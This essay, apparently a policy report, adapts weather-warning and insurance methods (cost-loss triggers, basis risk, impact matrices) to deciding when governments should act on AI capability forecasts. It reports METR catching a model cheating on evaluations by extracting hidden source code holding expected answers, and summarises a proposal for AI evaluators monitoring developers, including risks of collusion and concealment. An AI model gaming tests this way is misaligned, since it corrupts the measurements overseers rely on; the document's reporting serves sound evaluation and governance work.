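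METR's suite had this problem soon after METR expanded it. The January 2026 version had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Only five tasks were 16 hours or longer, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, with a reading of 16 hours or more, it warned that readings above that level were unreliable. Anyone who had set a trigger at 40 hours in January would have been relying on a suite that couldn't measure reliably above 16 hours.

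Because there are so few long tasks, small decisions can greatly change the estimated time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes on the private ones alone. A handful of published tasks, mostly in AI research, account for the difference. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them.

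In the same analysis, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to nine when the analyst changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This happened because the curve has only one slope. Failures on very easy tasks flatten it, and a flatter curve reaches the 50 per cent line at a longer task length. Other reasonable curves lower recent models' horizons by up to 35 per cent. Most of these variations stay within METR's published margins of error, but those margins are wide, often a factor of two in each direction.

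*You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* accepts that the trend is visible over several years but argues that noise hides it over shorter periods. This is a serious objection to using time horizons as a trigger, because a ministry with nine months to act has to read the trend over months. *How to game the METR plot* makes a similar complaint about 2025, when frontier progress was in the range of one- to four-hour tasks, where METR's original suite had only 14 tasks.

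Evaluators can also disagree about what counts as a success. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally counts attempts that involve cheating as failures, which gave a horizon of 11.3 hours. Excluding them gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours.

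A 40-hour trigger would have started action under two of those three rules. METR considered none of the figures robust. It judged from other test results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Insurers have met a similar problem with hurricanes. Thompson and Gibbins describe a catastrophe bond for Mexico, a contract meant to pay out if a storm's central pressure fell low enough. It paid nothing after Hurricane Odile in 2014 and a reduced sum after Hurricane Patricia in 2015. In both cases, a storm chaser's unofficial readings significantly influenced the pressure estimate. An insurer or its client could send someone to take such readings and disclose only the helpful ones. Thompson and Gibbins recommend official instruments and contract wording that settles doubtful cases in advance.

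An AI trigger should specify the success rate, the test and its version, how to treat cheating, and which body's result counts. It should also specify a replacement test and its threshold in case the original test saturates. An AI developer that would face new restrictions has an obvious interest in how these terms are set.

### Bad luck and wrong models

A carefully worded trigger can still give the wrong result. Thompson and Gibbins divide this basis risk into two types. Type I is the ordinary uncertainty of a single event. If a forecaster gives a 75 per cent chance of a flood and no flood comes, the forecast may still have been good. If the forecaster is reliable, a quarter of many such forecasts should be followed by no flood, and a scheme can budget for that.

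Type II basis risk arises when the forecast probabilities are wrong. If floods follow only 40 per cent of the forecasts that gave a 75 per cent chance, the scheme will spend too much on false alarms, even when averaged over many events. If the forecasts are too low, people will go without help.

Malawi suffered an error of this second type in the drought of 2015–16. The government had bought insurance from African Risk Capacity, an African Union agency whose computer model uses rainfall and crop data to estimate how many people a drought will affect. Malawi declared a disaster in April 2016, and about 6.5 million people eventually needed food aid, but the model's estimate was far too low to trigger a payout. Thompson and Gibbins link the failure to inappropriate data about crop planting. The model was based on a slow-maturing maize, but many farmers had planted a faster-maturing kind that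 needed rain at different times. The insurer reviewed the case and agreed to pay about $8 million, but the money did not arrive until early 2017.

Malawi's policy had a clear trigger and funding, but neither helped because the model was based on the wrong crop. Local farmers and officials could have corrected the error before the season began. Thompson and Gibbins therefore recommend local data and local scrutiny for any model used to decide a payout.

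AI forecasts carry both types of risk. A Type I risk would be a single developer's failed training run, which could delay a threshold by some months. A Type II risk would be a doubling time that no longer fits, or tests that poorly match real attacks, as the model's maize poorly matched the maize in Malawi. Pooling many projects, as an insurer does, helps with Type I risk but does little for Type II if all the projects rely on the same trend.

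### How weather forecasters check their forecasts

Weather forecasters assess many forecasts together because one bad outcome is not enough to identify which type of error caused it. To check reliability, they take all the times they gave an event, say, a 75 per cent chance and see whether it happened about 75 per cent of the time. For a trigger, they also count hits, misses and false alarms.

Suppose a flood trigger starts action 20 times, and a flood follows 15 times. Another ten floods come without a trigger. There were 25 floods, so the hit rate is 15/25, or 60 per cent. The false-alarm ratio is 5/20, or 25 per cent. Lowering the trigger's threshold would usually raise both figures, because it would catch more floods but also start action more often when no flood follows.

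Another measure, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 75 per cent forecast scores 0.0625 if the event happens and 0.5625 if it doesn't. Thompson and Gibbins recommend proper scores such as this one, which forecasters cannot expect to improve by stating a probability they do not believe.

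These checks need a lot of events. If a perfectly reliable forecast gives a 75 per cent chance of flooding on 20 occasions, anywhere from 11 to 18 floods would not be unusual. Meteorologists can lengthen the record by running today's model on past years' weather. But Thompson and Gibbins's respondents suggest that many humanitarian agencies choose forecasts for their availability and the provider's reputation, without evaluating their skill for the decision at hand.

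AI forecasters have a much shorter record. Each threshold can be crossed for the first time only once, and the next may be a different kind of event. The tests change between forecasts, as METR's did in November. Many forecasts are trend lines without probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few resolved forecasts to calibrate its methods, and they call for independent checks on its most influential models.

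Some forecasts cannot resolve because the threshold is too vague. *Where Would Good Forecasts Most Help AI Governance Efforts?* tries to turn OpenAI's "critical" level for biological and chemical weapons into a question with a definite answer. Part of its definition involves comparing an expert who has the model with a matched expert who doesn't, over the same period, and having a panel judge how dangerous the result is. Few governments could arrange this experiment quickly, and running it would be dangerous.

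Forecasters could build a record faster by predicting smaller events more often. Each quarter, the invented ministry could ask several forecasters for the probability that a model will complete 20, 25 or all 32 steps of AISI's range within six months, then publish and score their answers. After two years it would have a few dozen results. The results would overlap heavily, since one strong model could settle several questions at once, but they would show whether a forecaster consistently underestimated the pace of progress.

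### Test results and harm

A forecast can predict test scores reliably without predicting harm. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and its human times come from people who are new to the project. Models do much worse when METR grades their work as a whole. In November METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in the full title of the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

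In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that models manage far shorter tasks in messy real work than on tests, and that the gap is growing. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that models could complete in OpenAI's internal work at an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than METR's trend or the AI 2027 scenario implied.

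His evidence should make planners cautious about forecasts of automated research or mass job losses, but it gives them less reason to doubt forecasts of cyberattacks. An intrusion either gives the attacker control of the machine or doesn't, and this clear feedback makes an attack more like METR's tasks than most office work is.

Before a capability seen in a test can disrupt a hospital, someone has to publish an open-weight model of similar ability, an attacker has to choose to use it against hospitals, and the hospital has to have a weakness the model can exploit. A trend in task length doesn't measure any of these steps.

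A general trend would have dated the ministry's threshold too late. In late October 2025, when the invented ministry had to start, the longest time horizon METR had measured was GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes, and its long-run doubling time was 196 days. Reaching the 20 hours of AISI's range would take 3.1 doublings. Counted from GPT-5's release, that gives April 2027, a year after Claude Mythos Preview finished the range.

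Much of that error came from a difference in success rates. METR's trend is for a 50 per cent success rate, and Mythos Preview succeeded only three times in ten. In METR's formula with β at 1, a model succeeds three times in ten on tasks about 2.3 times as long as its 50 per cent horizon. Adjusting for this removes 1.2 doublings and moves the forecast eight months earlier, to August 2026. The ministry would still have started too late.

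AISI's cyber trend would have been a better basis, with METR's as a check. To use either trend in a trigger, the ministry has to turn the forecast dates into a probability. METR's figures of January 2026, without the adjustment for success rate, put a 20-hour horizon in May, August or December 2026, depending on the doubling time. If the ministry gives each date equal weight, the chance that models will reach the threshold by the end of August is two in three. If it gives the fastest trend half the weight and splits the rest equally, the chance is three in four. The weights are a matter of judgement, and the ministry should record them with its reasons so that someone can later check how sound they were.

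## Set the probability at which action starts

Once the hypothetical health ministry has a forecast it is willing to use, it has to decide how high the probability must be before it spends money. Meteorologists make this kind of decision with the cost-loss rule, which compares the cost of acting with the loss that acting would avoid.

### The cost-loss rule

Let p be the probability that an event happens within a fixed period, and L the loss if it happens and nobody has prepared. Acting costs C whether or not the event happens, and reduces the loss by A if it does.

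| | Event happens | No event |
|---|---|---|
| Act | C + L − A | C |
| Do nothing | L | 0 |

On average, acting costs C + p(L − A) and doing nothing costs pL. Acting is cheaper when C + p(L − A) < pL. The term pL appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves C < pA, or

p > C/A

The fraction C/A is the cost-loss ratio. It is the lowest probability at which the loss prevented by acting is, on average, at least as large as the cost. The total loss L drops out, however large it is, because only the part that the action would prevent counts. If C is larger than A, no forecast justifies the action.

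Suppose, with invented figures, that patching the hospitals costs 40 million, and that it saves 200 million if open-weight models cross the ministry's threshold within 18 months. The trigger probability is 40/200, or 20 per cent. A forecast of 35 per cent justifies the programme, because the expected saving is 0.35 × 200 = 70 million, 30 million more than the cost.

The ministry has to calculate the 200 million with care, because a model that can attack a hospital may never be used to attack one. Suppose patching would save 400 million if criminals used such models against the ministry's hospitals, and the ministry thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of this once the models are available. Then A is half of 400 million, or 200 million. If the ministry used 400 million by mistake, its trigger would fall to 10 per cent and it would start patching too readily.

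A single figure of 35 per cent also hides the forecasters' uncertainty. The ministry's forecasters may only be able to say that the probability lies between 10 and 50 per cent. The expected saving is 20 million at 10 per cent, which is half the cost of the programme, and 100 million at 50 per cent. The rule therefore justifies the programme at the top of the range but not at the bottom.

The ministry could average the values in the range, since the expected saving rises in proportion to p, but arithmetic doesn't determine which weights are right. If the ministry gives every value equal weight, the average is 30 per cent and it should act. If it considers only the two ends and gives the lower one three times the weight of the upper, the average is exactly 20 per cent.

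The rule also counts losing a million as no worse than spending a million. A ministry that could not recover from the loss has reason to act at a lower probability, just as a household buys fire insurance even though the insurer profits from it.

### A cheap first stage and the value of waiting

The ministry can start with part of the programme and decide on the rest later. The World Food Programme split its Bangladesh scheme this way, with one trigger for readiness and another for payment. An extended version of the cost-loss rule shows when such a split is worthwhile.

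Suppose new test results in three months will move the forecast to either 80 per cent or 5 per cent. If today's forecast of 35 per cent is sound, the chance of the higher figure must be 40 per cent, because 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 5 = 35. A forecaster who expects the next revision to be upwards on average should raise the forecast now. AISI has had to shorten its estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks more than once, so a planner should ask AI forecasters whether they expect to shorten their estimates again.

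If the ministry waits for the new results without preparing, it finishes three months late, and the programme saves perhaps 120 million instead of 200 million. It can instead spend 4 million of the 40 million now on listing software, testing updates and signing contracts. If this preparation shortens the later work by three months, the ministry can wait for the results and still finish on time.

| Choice | Calculation (millions) | Expected net saving (millions) |
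|---|---|---|
| Start the whole programme now | 0.35 × 200 − 40 | 30 |
| Wait without preparing | 0.4 × (0.8 × 120 − 40) | 22.4 |
| Prepare now, decide in three months | 0.4 × (0.8 × 200 − 36) − 4 | 45.6 |

In the second and third rows, the ministry abandons the programme if the forecast falls to 5 per cent. If delay did no harm, waiting would be worth 0.4 × (0.8 × 200 − 40) = 48 million, so the better forecast would be worth 18 million. In this example, the harm from delay exceeds that gain, but the readiness stage recovers most of the gain.

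Officials can also agree on the readiness stage even if they cannot agree where the probability lies between 10 and 50 per cent. If the two possible results stay the same and only their chances change, preparing is worth 4.3 million at 10 per cent, compared with 3.7 million for waiting and a loss of 20 million for starting at once. At 50 per cent, preparing is worth 70.4 million and starting at once is worth 60 million.

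The value of the third choice depends largely on whether the preparation saves the time. If the ministry spends the 4 million and still finishes three months late, this choice is worth only 20 million, less than starting at once. The ministry also gains nothing by waiting if the new results leave the forecast at 35 per cent.

### False alarms and trust

A trigger of 20 per cent will produce many false alarms even if the forecasts are perfectly reliable. Thompson and Gibbins dislike the term "false alarm" because it suggests a fault in a system that is working as designed. But practitioners told them that false alarms and missed events erode trust, and people may ignore warnings they don't trust.

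*The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making* (LeClerc and Joslyn, 2015) tested this with a computer game. Students managed a company that kept a town's roads free of ice for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000 a night. If they did not salt and the temperature fell to freezing, they paid a $5,000 penalty. The cost-loss ratio was therefore 20 per cent, the same as the ministry's.

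Most of the students received advice from a computer aid, which recommended salting whenever the chance of freezing reached a set level. This level differed between groups. The temperature reached freezing on 18 nights. The last column gives the total cost for someone who followed the advice exactly.

| Aid recommends salting at | Nights with a recommendation | False alarms | Freezing nights missed | Total cost |
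|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 56 | 38 (68%) | 0 | $56,000 |
| 20 per cent | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2 | $55,000 |
| 30 per cent | 30 | 18 (60%) | 6 | $60,000 |
| 40 per cent | 15 | 8 (53%) | 11 | $70,000 |

The 20 per cent level was the cheapest, as the rule predicts, although nearly two-thirds of its recommendations were false alarms. Students followed the advice less at 10 and 40 per cent than at 20 and 30 per cent. The missed nights may have discouraged them at 40 per cent. Raising the level from 20 to 30 per cent did not significantly change how much they followed the advice or how good their decisions were. LeClerc and Joslyn described the cry-wolf effect in their results as significant but moderate, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015).

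Telling the students the probability along with the advice helped more, improving both their decisions and their willingness to follow the advice. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* reports a similar result from another cost-loss game, in which flat recommendations lost more credibility after false alarms than probabilities did. Explaining how the probabilities led to the recommendation was no substitute for giving the probabilities themselves.

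A probability alone can mislead people too. In an earlier version of the salting game, the cost-loss ratio was about 17 per cent. When the chance of freezing was slightly above that, students who saw the probability without advice salted less often than students who saw only a temperature. A 20 per cent chance probably sounded too low to justify paying for salt. If the ministry announces a 25 per cent forecast, it should also announce its 20 per cent trigger and explain that it expects most alarms at that level to be false.

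The participants were students playing for a few dollars. Evidence about real warnings comes mainly from tornado warnings in the United States, about three-quarters of which are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared areas with different false-alarm ratios. Where the ratio was one standard deviation higher, they estimated that a tornado would kill 12 to 29 per cent more people and injure 14 to 32 per cent more, other things being equal. The effect is large, but people in those areas may differ in ways the data did not capture.

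*Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness* (Sawada, Kanai and Kotani, 2022) reviews several surveys that disagree about how false alarms affect people's responses to warnings. In one set of telephone interviews, people responded less to tornado warnings in places with more false alarms, but the actual number did not predict how many false alarms people thought they had experienced. In a survey of 640 undergraduates, the odds of taking shelter fell by nearly 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in the perceived false-alarm ratio.

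But Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, ran four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no significant link between the actual false-alarm ratio and people's responses. People who perceived more false alarms were more likely to protect themselves. Surveys record what people say they do, so these results are not a direct test of the casualty figures.

Sawada and colleagues also simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose readiness depends half on its memory of past floods and half on its trust in warnings. Trust rises after each correct warning and falls after each false alarm or missed flood. When they left trust out and made preparation free, the best policy was to warn at almost any probability. With trust included, that policy did badly even though preparation was still free, because each false alarm weakened the response to the next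 flood, an effect they call an "implicit cost."

The effect was stronger where high levees made floods rare, since forecasters there had few chances to regain trust. Warnings about AI thresholds would be rarer still. But Sawada and colleagues assumed how fast trust rises and falls, so their simulation shows how the effect could work but not how large it is.

The ministry can add the implicit cost to its trigger. If each false alarm does further harm worth F, action pays when pA > C + (1 − p)F, which gives

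p > (C + F)/(A + F)

With F at 20 million, the trigger rises from 20 per cent to 60/220, or 27 per cent. Missed events also damage trust. If that damage costs 20 million per miss, adding it to the denominator lowers the trigger to 60/240, or 25 per cent.

F can also be negative. Unlike a flood that fails to arrive this week, a capability that fails to arrive this year may well arrive the next, so a false alarm about AI often means that the work was early. If half the value of the patching programme lasted until it was needed, F would be −20 million and the trigger would fall to 20/180, or 11 per cent. The ministry should not assume that all of its work will last, because patches become less useful as people find new flaws.

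### Forecasts of biological risk

Hospitals can estimate losses from past cyberattacks, but planners have to rely on judgement for an epidemic that someone causes with the help of AI. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reported estimates from 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people, and how various AI capabilities would change that chance.

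The median expert put the risk at 0.3 per cent for the year. That estimate rose to 1.5 per cent if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting laboratory experiments, and to 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4 per cent if AI companies made their models resist "jailbreaking" (tricks that get round a model's safety rules) and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

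These figures give the A in the cost-loss rule. In the influenza scenario, the safeguards cut the yearly risk by 0.85 percentage points. If such an epidemic costs $1 trillion, the expected saving is $8.5 billion a year. If the safeguards cost $1 billion a year, they are worth having once the chance that AI has reached this capability exceeds 1/8.5, or about 12 per cent. Both dollar figures are invented, but the calculation shows how a small reduction in risk can justify a large expense.

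Most of the forecasters expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey. A government that had planned to start work two years before the median date would not yet have started when the capability arrived.

In a later experiment, forecasters erred in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, and others also had AI models from mid-2025, several with their biological safeguards removed. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was that 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group would finish all three tasks. The actual figures were 6.6 per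 cent and 5.2 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Superforecasters came closest, predicting 16 per cent for the AI group, while virologists predicted 40 per cent. Forecasters therefore expected AI to reach the test score much later than it did, and to help novices with lab work more than it did. A trigger tied to the virology test would have started action before models of that period gave novices any measurable help with these tasks. That may be the right time to start on safeguards that take a long time to put in place, but the government should not treat the score as evidence that novices can already do the work. The trial also provides little evidence about newer models. When the forecasters were asked to imagine a repeat in which AI raised the success rate fivefold, they raised their estimate of the outbreak risk from 0.3 to 0.7 per cent.

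### Letting AI forecasts trigger a pause

Outside forecasters can see a company's published results but not its current training runs. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes having several AI models, called "evaluators", make forecasts using inside information. A public agency or its contractor would give them read-only access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading developer. Each evaluator would estimate the chance of specified disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned.

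When the probability passed a set level, regulators would intervene, most naturally by pausing development of frontier models. Human auditors would then examine the developer's work. Development could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. This rule for ending the pause is a useful addition because most triggers specify only when action starts.

Abaluck wants each question to be as exact as a betting contract. In one example, OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 2028 without stronger biological safeguards. The evaluators would estimate the chance that access to GPT-7 is a substantial cause of an AI-assisted incident that kills at least a million people by June 2029.

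Abaluck also proposes safeguards against evasion. Using evaluators from different sources would make collusion harder, and developers would not know which ones were in use. The evaluators would run without an outgoing network connection, to protect trade secrets, and would release only probabilities and sealed explanations for the regulator. Companies that hid information would face penalties as severe as losing permission to train models. He accepts that regulators probably cannot entirely stop an AI model from hiding code from the evaluators.

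Abaluck's evidence on forecasting skill comes from ForecastBench, a public test that scores predictions once the answers are known. The best models have improved since 2024 and now do about as well as the median member of the public, but still worse than superforecasters. This is more cautious than Astral Codex Ten's assessment, which put AI level with the best humans on ordinary questions. The comparison is indirect because people answered only the July 2024 questions. Abaluck had to link their scores to those of newer models through two older models that had answered both those questions and later ones.

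For this reason he would keep superforecasters involved until the evaluators had matched them. He would also test the evaluators on events that happen often, such as release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. These tests would show whether inside access improves ordinary forecasts, but not whether the evaluators can tell a one per cent chance of a disaster from a three per cent chance.

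Pausing makes the forecasting record harder to check. If a regulator stops the release of GPT-7, nobody learns what would have happened otherwise, so the forecast that caused the pause can never be scored. Only forecasts too low to trigger action could be scored.

Abaluck writes that the threshold for a shutdown is "difficult to determine", because even a modest risk to human existence could justify one. His only firm figure is that a risk of extinction above 10 per cent within a year would require immediate action, and he leaves the rest to separate analysis. He also admits that a forecast of disaster does not identify the right response. To choose one, a regulator would need to know how much each possible measure would reduce the risk (A in the cost-loss rule).

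Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, suggest a more gradual control. Their regulator limits how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and adjusts the limit as evidence arrives. Evidence comes both from using the technology on a larger scale, which is risky because nobody can undo the scaling, and from waiting, which delays the benefits.

They prove that, within their model, such a limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, no matter what the company privately learns or how much more it stands to gain than society does. A company that moves more slowly than the limit allows does no harm, since stopping remains an option. They also show that the limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to abandon halfway. A regulator that announces a pause may have reason to abandon it if the losses from pausing seem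 too great when the time comes.

The guarantee covers what the company knows and wants. It doesn't protect a regulator whose beliefs are wrong, because the regulator sets the limit from its estimates of how likely and how severe the technology's harms are. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, and think AI may still be some distance from needing any. A speed limit would spread the consequences of a mistaken forecast over many small adjustments, while Abaluck's trigger would concentrate them in one decision. The speed limit would also give an organisation like the invented ministry more time to finish its work.

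### Extreme losses and tiny probabilities

The cost-loss rule becomes hard to use when the loss is extreme. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause an outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Before the forecasters learned the results of the laboratory trial, their median estimate was 0.3 per cent. A quarter of them gave 0.005 per cent or less, and another quarter gave 1 per cent or more, which is at least 200 times as high.

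Suppose a government can halve this risk for $1 billion a year. If the outbreak would cost $1 trillion, A is $500 billion and the trigger is 0.2 per cent. At the median forecast of 0.3 per cent, the measure saves an expected $1.5 billion, so it is worth buying. The expected saving is $25 million at 0.005 per cent and $5 billion at 1 per cent. After the forecasters saw the trial's results, their median fell to 0.2 per cent, the same as the trigger.

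How the government combines the forecasts also matters. The median is unaffected by how high the highest forecasts are, while an average can depend almost entirely on them. For three forecasts of 0.005, 0.3 and 1 per cent, the median is 0.3 and the average about 0.44. The government should choose its method before it sees the numbers, so that officials can't pick whichever gives the answer they want.

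The trigger probability is very low when the risk is human extinction. Suppose a pause costs $1 trillion and would prevent the deaths of eight billion people, with each life valued at only $1 million. The avoided loss, A, is then $8,000 trillion, and the trigger is about 0.0125 per cent, 800 times lower than Abaluck's 10 per cent. No forecaster has a track record that could support a figure this small. An event with a yearly chance of 0.01 per cent happens once in 10,000 years on average, and one with a chance of 0.1 per cent happens once in 1,000 years, so we cannot learn from experience which forecast is right.

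One response is that a government should be more cautious than the average suggests, because extinction leaves no later chance to recover the loss. This is a good reason not to dismiss small probabilities. But a pause could also increase the danger, for instance if less careful developers took the lead while others stopped. If a pause lowered the risk from one group by 0.02 percentage points and raised the risk from another by 0.03, A would be negative and no probability of disaster would justify the pause. When the loss is this large, the decision depends on differences in risk that are too small to measure.

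Cheaper measures need less agreement. A measure that costs $10 million a year and cuts the outbreak risk by a tenth has an A of $100 billion and a trigger of 0.01 per cent. The median forecaster's estimate is 30 times the trigger, so even a forecaster who thinks the median is ten times too high should support the measure. The most sceptical quarter of forecasters, whose estimates are 0.005 per cent or less, would still have reason to oppose it.

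## Build the warning scale from likelihood and impact

The hypothetical health ministry's 20 per cent trigger applies only to its patching programme. Hospitals must also decide whether to postpone a software upgrade or put more technicians on the night shift, for example, and each choice has its own drawbacks. To decide, managers need to know how likely an attack is and how much harm it would do. Weather services also have to warn many people who will respond in different ways, and some now grade their warnings by expected damage.

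### From the strength of a storm to its effects

A traditional weather warning has a fixed threshold, such as wind above a set speed. The threshold is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for the circumstances that determine how much harm the weather does. Heavy rain causes more trouble on city roads at eight in the morning than on farmland at midnight. In *WMO Guidelines on Multi-hazard Impact-based Forecast and Warning Services*, Fleming, Rogers and colleagues (2015) advise members of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) to concentrate on "what the weather will do".

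One of their examples is Tropical Cyclone Fitow, which reached the Chinese mainland in October 2013. Shanghai had 156 mm of rain in 18 hours, the most in any 18-hour period since 1961. The city's weather service followed its procedures and raised the alert level as the rain got worse, to orange at 5:36 a.m. and to red at 7:38 a.m. It was the first day of work and school after a national holiday, and by the time many people understood how serious the flooding was, they were stuck in traffic. The service had alerted more than 18 million people, but the public asked why the warnings had come so late.

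A month later Typhoon Haiyan struck the Philippines. By the following January, officials had reported 6,201 deaths. The national weather service had warned accurately of heavy rain and wind, but many people died in the storm surge, the seawater the wind drove ashore. Fleming and colleagues think more people would probably have left the coast, and left sooner, if they had known more about the surge.

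Forecasters can move towards impacts in stages. The guidelines show how the wording of a warning about heavy rain might change:

| Kind of warning | What it tells people | What forecasters need to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | 30–40 mm of rain between 2 p.m. and midnight | Hazard |
| Varying threshold | 15–20 mm of rain during the afternoon rush hour | Hazard and vulnerability |
| Impact-based | 20–30 mm of rain, with possible road closures across the south-east | Hazard and vulnerability |
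| Impact | About an hour's delay on a named road | Hazard, vulnerability and exposure |

Thresholds that vary by place already allow for some local differences. Forecasters in Croatia used a maximum temperature of 32.1°C as the threshold for a moderate heatwave in the town of Gospić and 35.5°C in Knin. The most detailed warnings also require data on who and what is exposed, which weather services often have to get from other agencies. For a storm in October 2013, the Met Office, Britain's weather service, modelled the risk of vehicles overturning on roads and found that the greatest risk was not where it expected the strongest winds.

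WMO later published a second part of the guidelines with examples of good practice. According to WMO, worldwide adoption of these services was still at a very early stage.

News that an AI model has finished AISI's cyber range is like a fixed-threshold warning, because it describes only the hazard. In an impact-based warning, the ministry would also describe possible consequences, such as a small clinic with unpatched booking software losing its appointments system for several days.

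### How the British matrix works

The Met Office replaced its threshold-based warnings with impact-based ones in 2011 (Met Office, *How are weather warnings categorised?*). It now warns of eight kinds of weather up to seven days ahead. Clements (2025), in *Met Office Weather Warnings*, describes the warnings as a single service for the public and emergency responders.

Each warning is yellow, amber or red. The forecaster judges how bad the effects could be and how likely they are, then ticks one box in a grid called a risk matrix. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement*, a user guide to the daily flood forecasts for England and Wales, set out every box of the flood version in April 2026:

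| Likelihood | Minimal impact | Minor impact | Significant impact | Severe impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Green | Yellow | Amber | Red |
| Medium | Green | Yellow | Amber | Amber |
| Low | Green | Green | Yellow | Amber |
| Very low | Green | Green | Yellow | Yellow |

In October 2026 the Met Office and the flood agencies introduced a common matrix for weather and flood warnings. According to the Met Office's *Weather warnings guide*, this slightly changed the weather matrix and the names of its impact levels, which are now minor, moderate, significant and extreme.

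Tables of examples help forecasters choose the impact level. The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* lists loose debris as a minor effect of wind, a few power cuts as moderate, slates coming off roofs as significant, and roofs blowing off as extreme. Forecasters also consider the time of day, the time of year, local events and how wet the ground already is. For rain, where flooding is the main danger, they consult the official flood agencies. The tables leave out secondary effects such as staff absence and difficulty delivering health care, so a health ministry would have to write its own tables.

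Yellow covers five boxes in the flood matrix. It can mean that minor flooding is probable or that severe flooding is possible but not expected, since both can deserve the same level of attention. But a household facing minor flooding might only move its car, while one facing a small chance of severe flooding might work out how to leave. The Met Office therefore tells people to check which box the forecaster has ticked. The Flood Forecasting Centre rarely uses the "very low likelihood, severe impact" box, and when it does, it often aims to give early notice of an event that is still some days away.

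Forecasters can also give a less likely event the higher warning colour if its expected impact is greater. The Flood Forecasting Centre's *Flood Guidance Statement* (2025) for 7 September gave significant surface flooding a very low likelihood, and the overall risk was yellow. Two days later, the Centre gave minor coastal flooding a low likelihood, one level higher, but the overall risk was green.

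### Storm Austen on the matrix

As Storm Austen approached south-west England in October 2026, a yellow wind warning was already in force across a wide area when the Met Office issued an amber warning for Cornwall, the Isles of Scilly and part of Devon. In *Amber warning issued as Storm Austen approaches*, the Met Office's deputy chief forecaster said the storm's exact track was still uncertain, but confidence in disruptive winds had increased.

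LBC's *Amber weather warning in place as 'damaging' winds strike Britain* (2026) reports that the Met Office considered flying debris "likely" and thought the storm would "probably" damage some buildings, such as by blowing tiles off roofs. Danger from flying debris and dislodged slates are significant impacts in the wind table, and "probable" means medium likelihood in the flood guide. Medium likelihood and significant impact give amber, the colour the Met Office chose. This reconstruction uses the flood guide's vocabulary and April matrix for a wind warning, so the forecaster may have ticked a different amber box.

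If forecasters had given the same damage a low likelihood, the warning would have been yellow. A warning can therefore rise from yellow to amber because forecasters become more certain of the damage, even if the amount they expect stays the same.

The season mattered too. The chief forecaster pointed out that the trees were still in leaf, so falling branches could block roads and railways during the Friday morning commute. Under a fixed wind threshold, an October storm would get the same warning as an equally windy January storm.

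### Whether people understand and act

People who understand a warning better do not necessarily do more about it. In 2018 Sally Potter and colleagues published a survey experiment in which New Zealanders read either a conventional weather warning for a hypothetical storm or one that described the storm's likely impacts. Those who read about the impacts felt more threatened, were more concerned and understood the possible effects better, but were no more likely to say they would protect themselves. The study measured intentions, and people may behave differently in a real storm.

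In surveys after real weather, many people say they respond to warnings. The Met Office's *Young people most likely to act on weather warnings after record summer*, published in October 2026, reports that 75 per cent of people aged 18 to 24 said forecasts, warnings and advice about hot weather had made them do something differently. In the same age group, 44 per cent said they took warnings more seriously after that summer, compared with 21 per cent of people aged 55 and over. Only 17 per cent of the young adults felt fully prepared for severe winter weather. The survey did not compare kinds of warning, so it cannot show whether describing impacts made any difference.

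The argument for impact-based warnings therefore rests largely on cases such as Haiyan and Fitow, where conventional warnings lacked something people needed. These cases make the argument plausible, but we can't test whether better warnings would have changed the outcome. A clear warning also achieves little if the authorities are slow to respond, as they were to a red warning in Valencia in October 2024.

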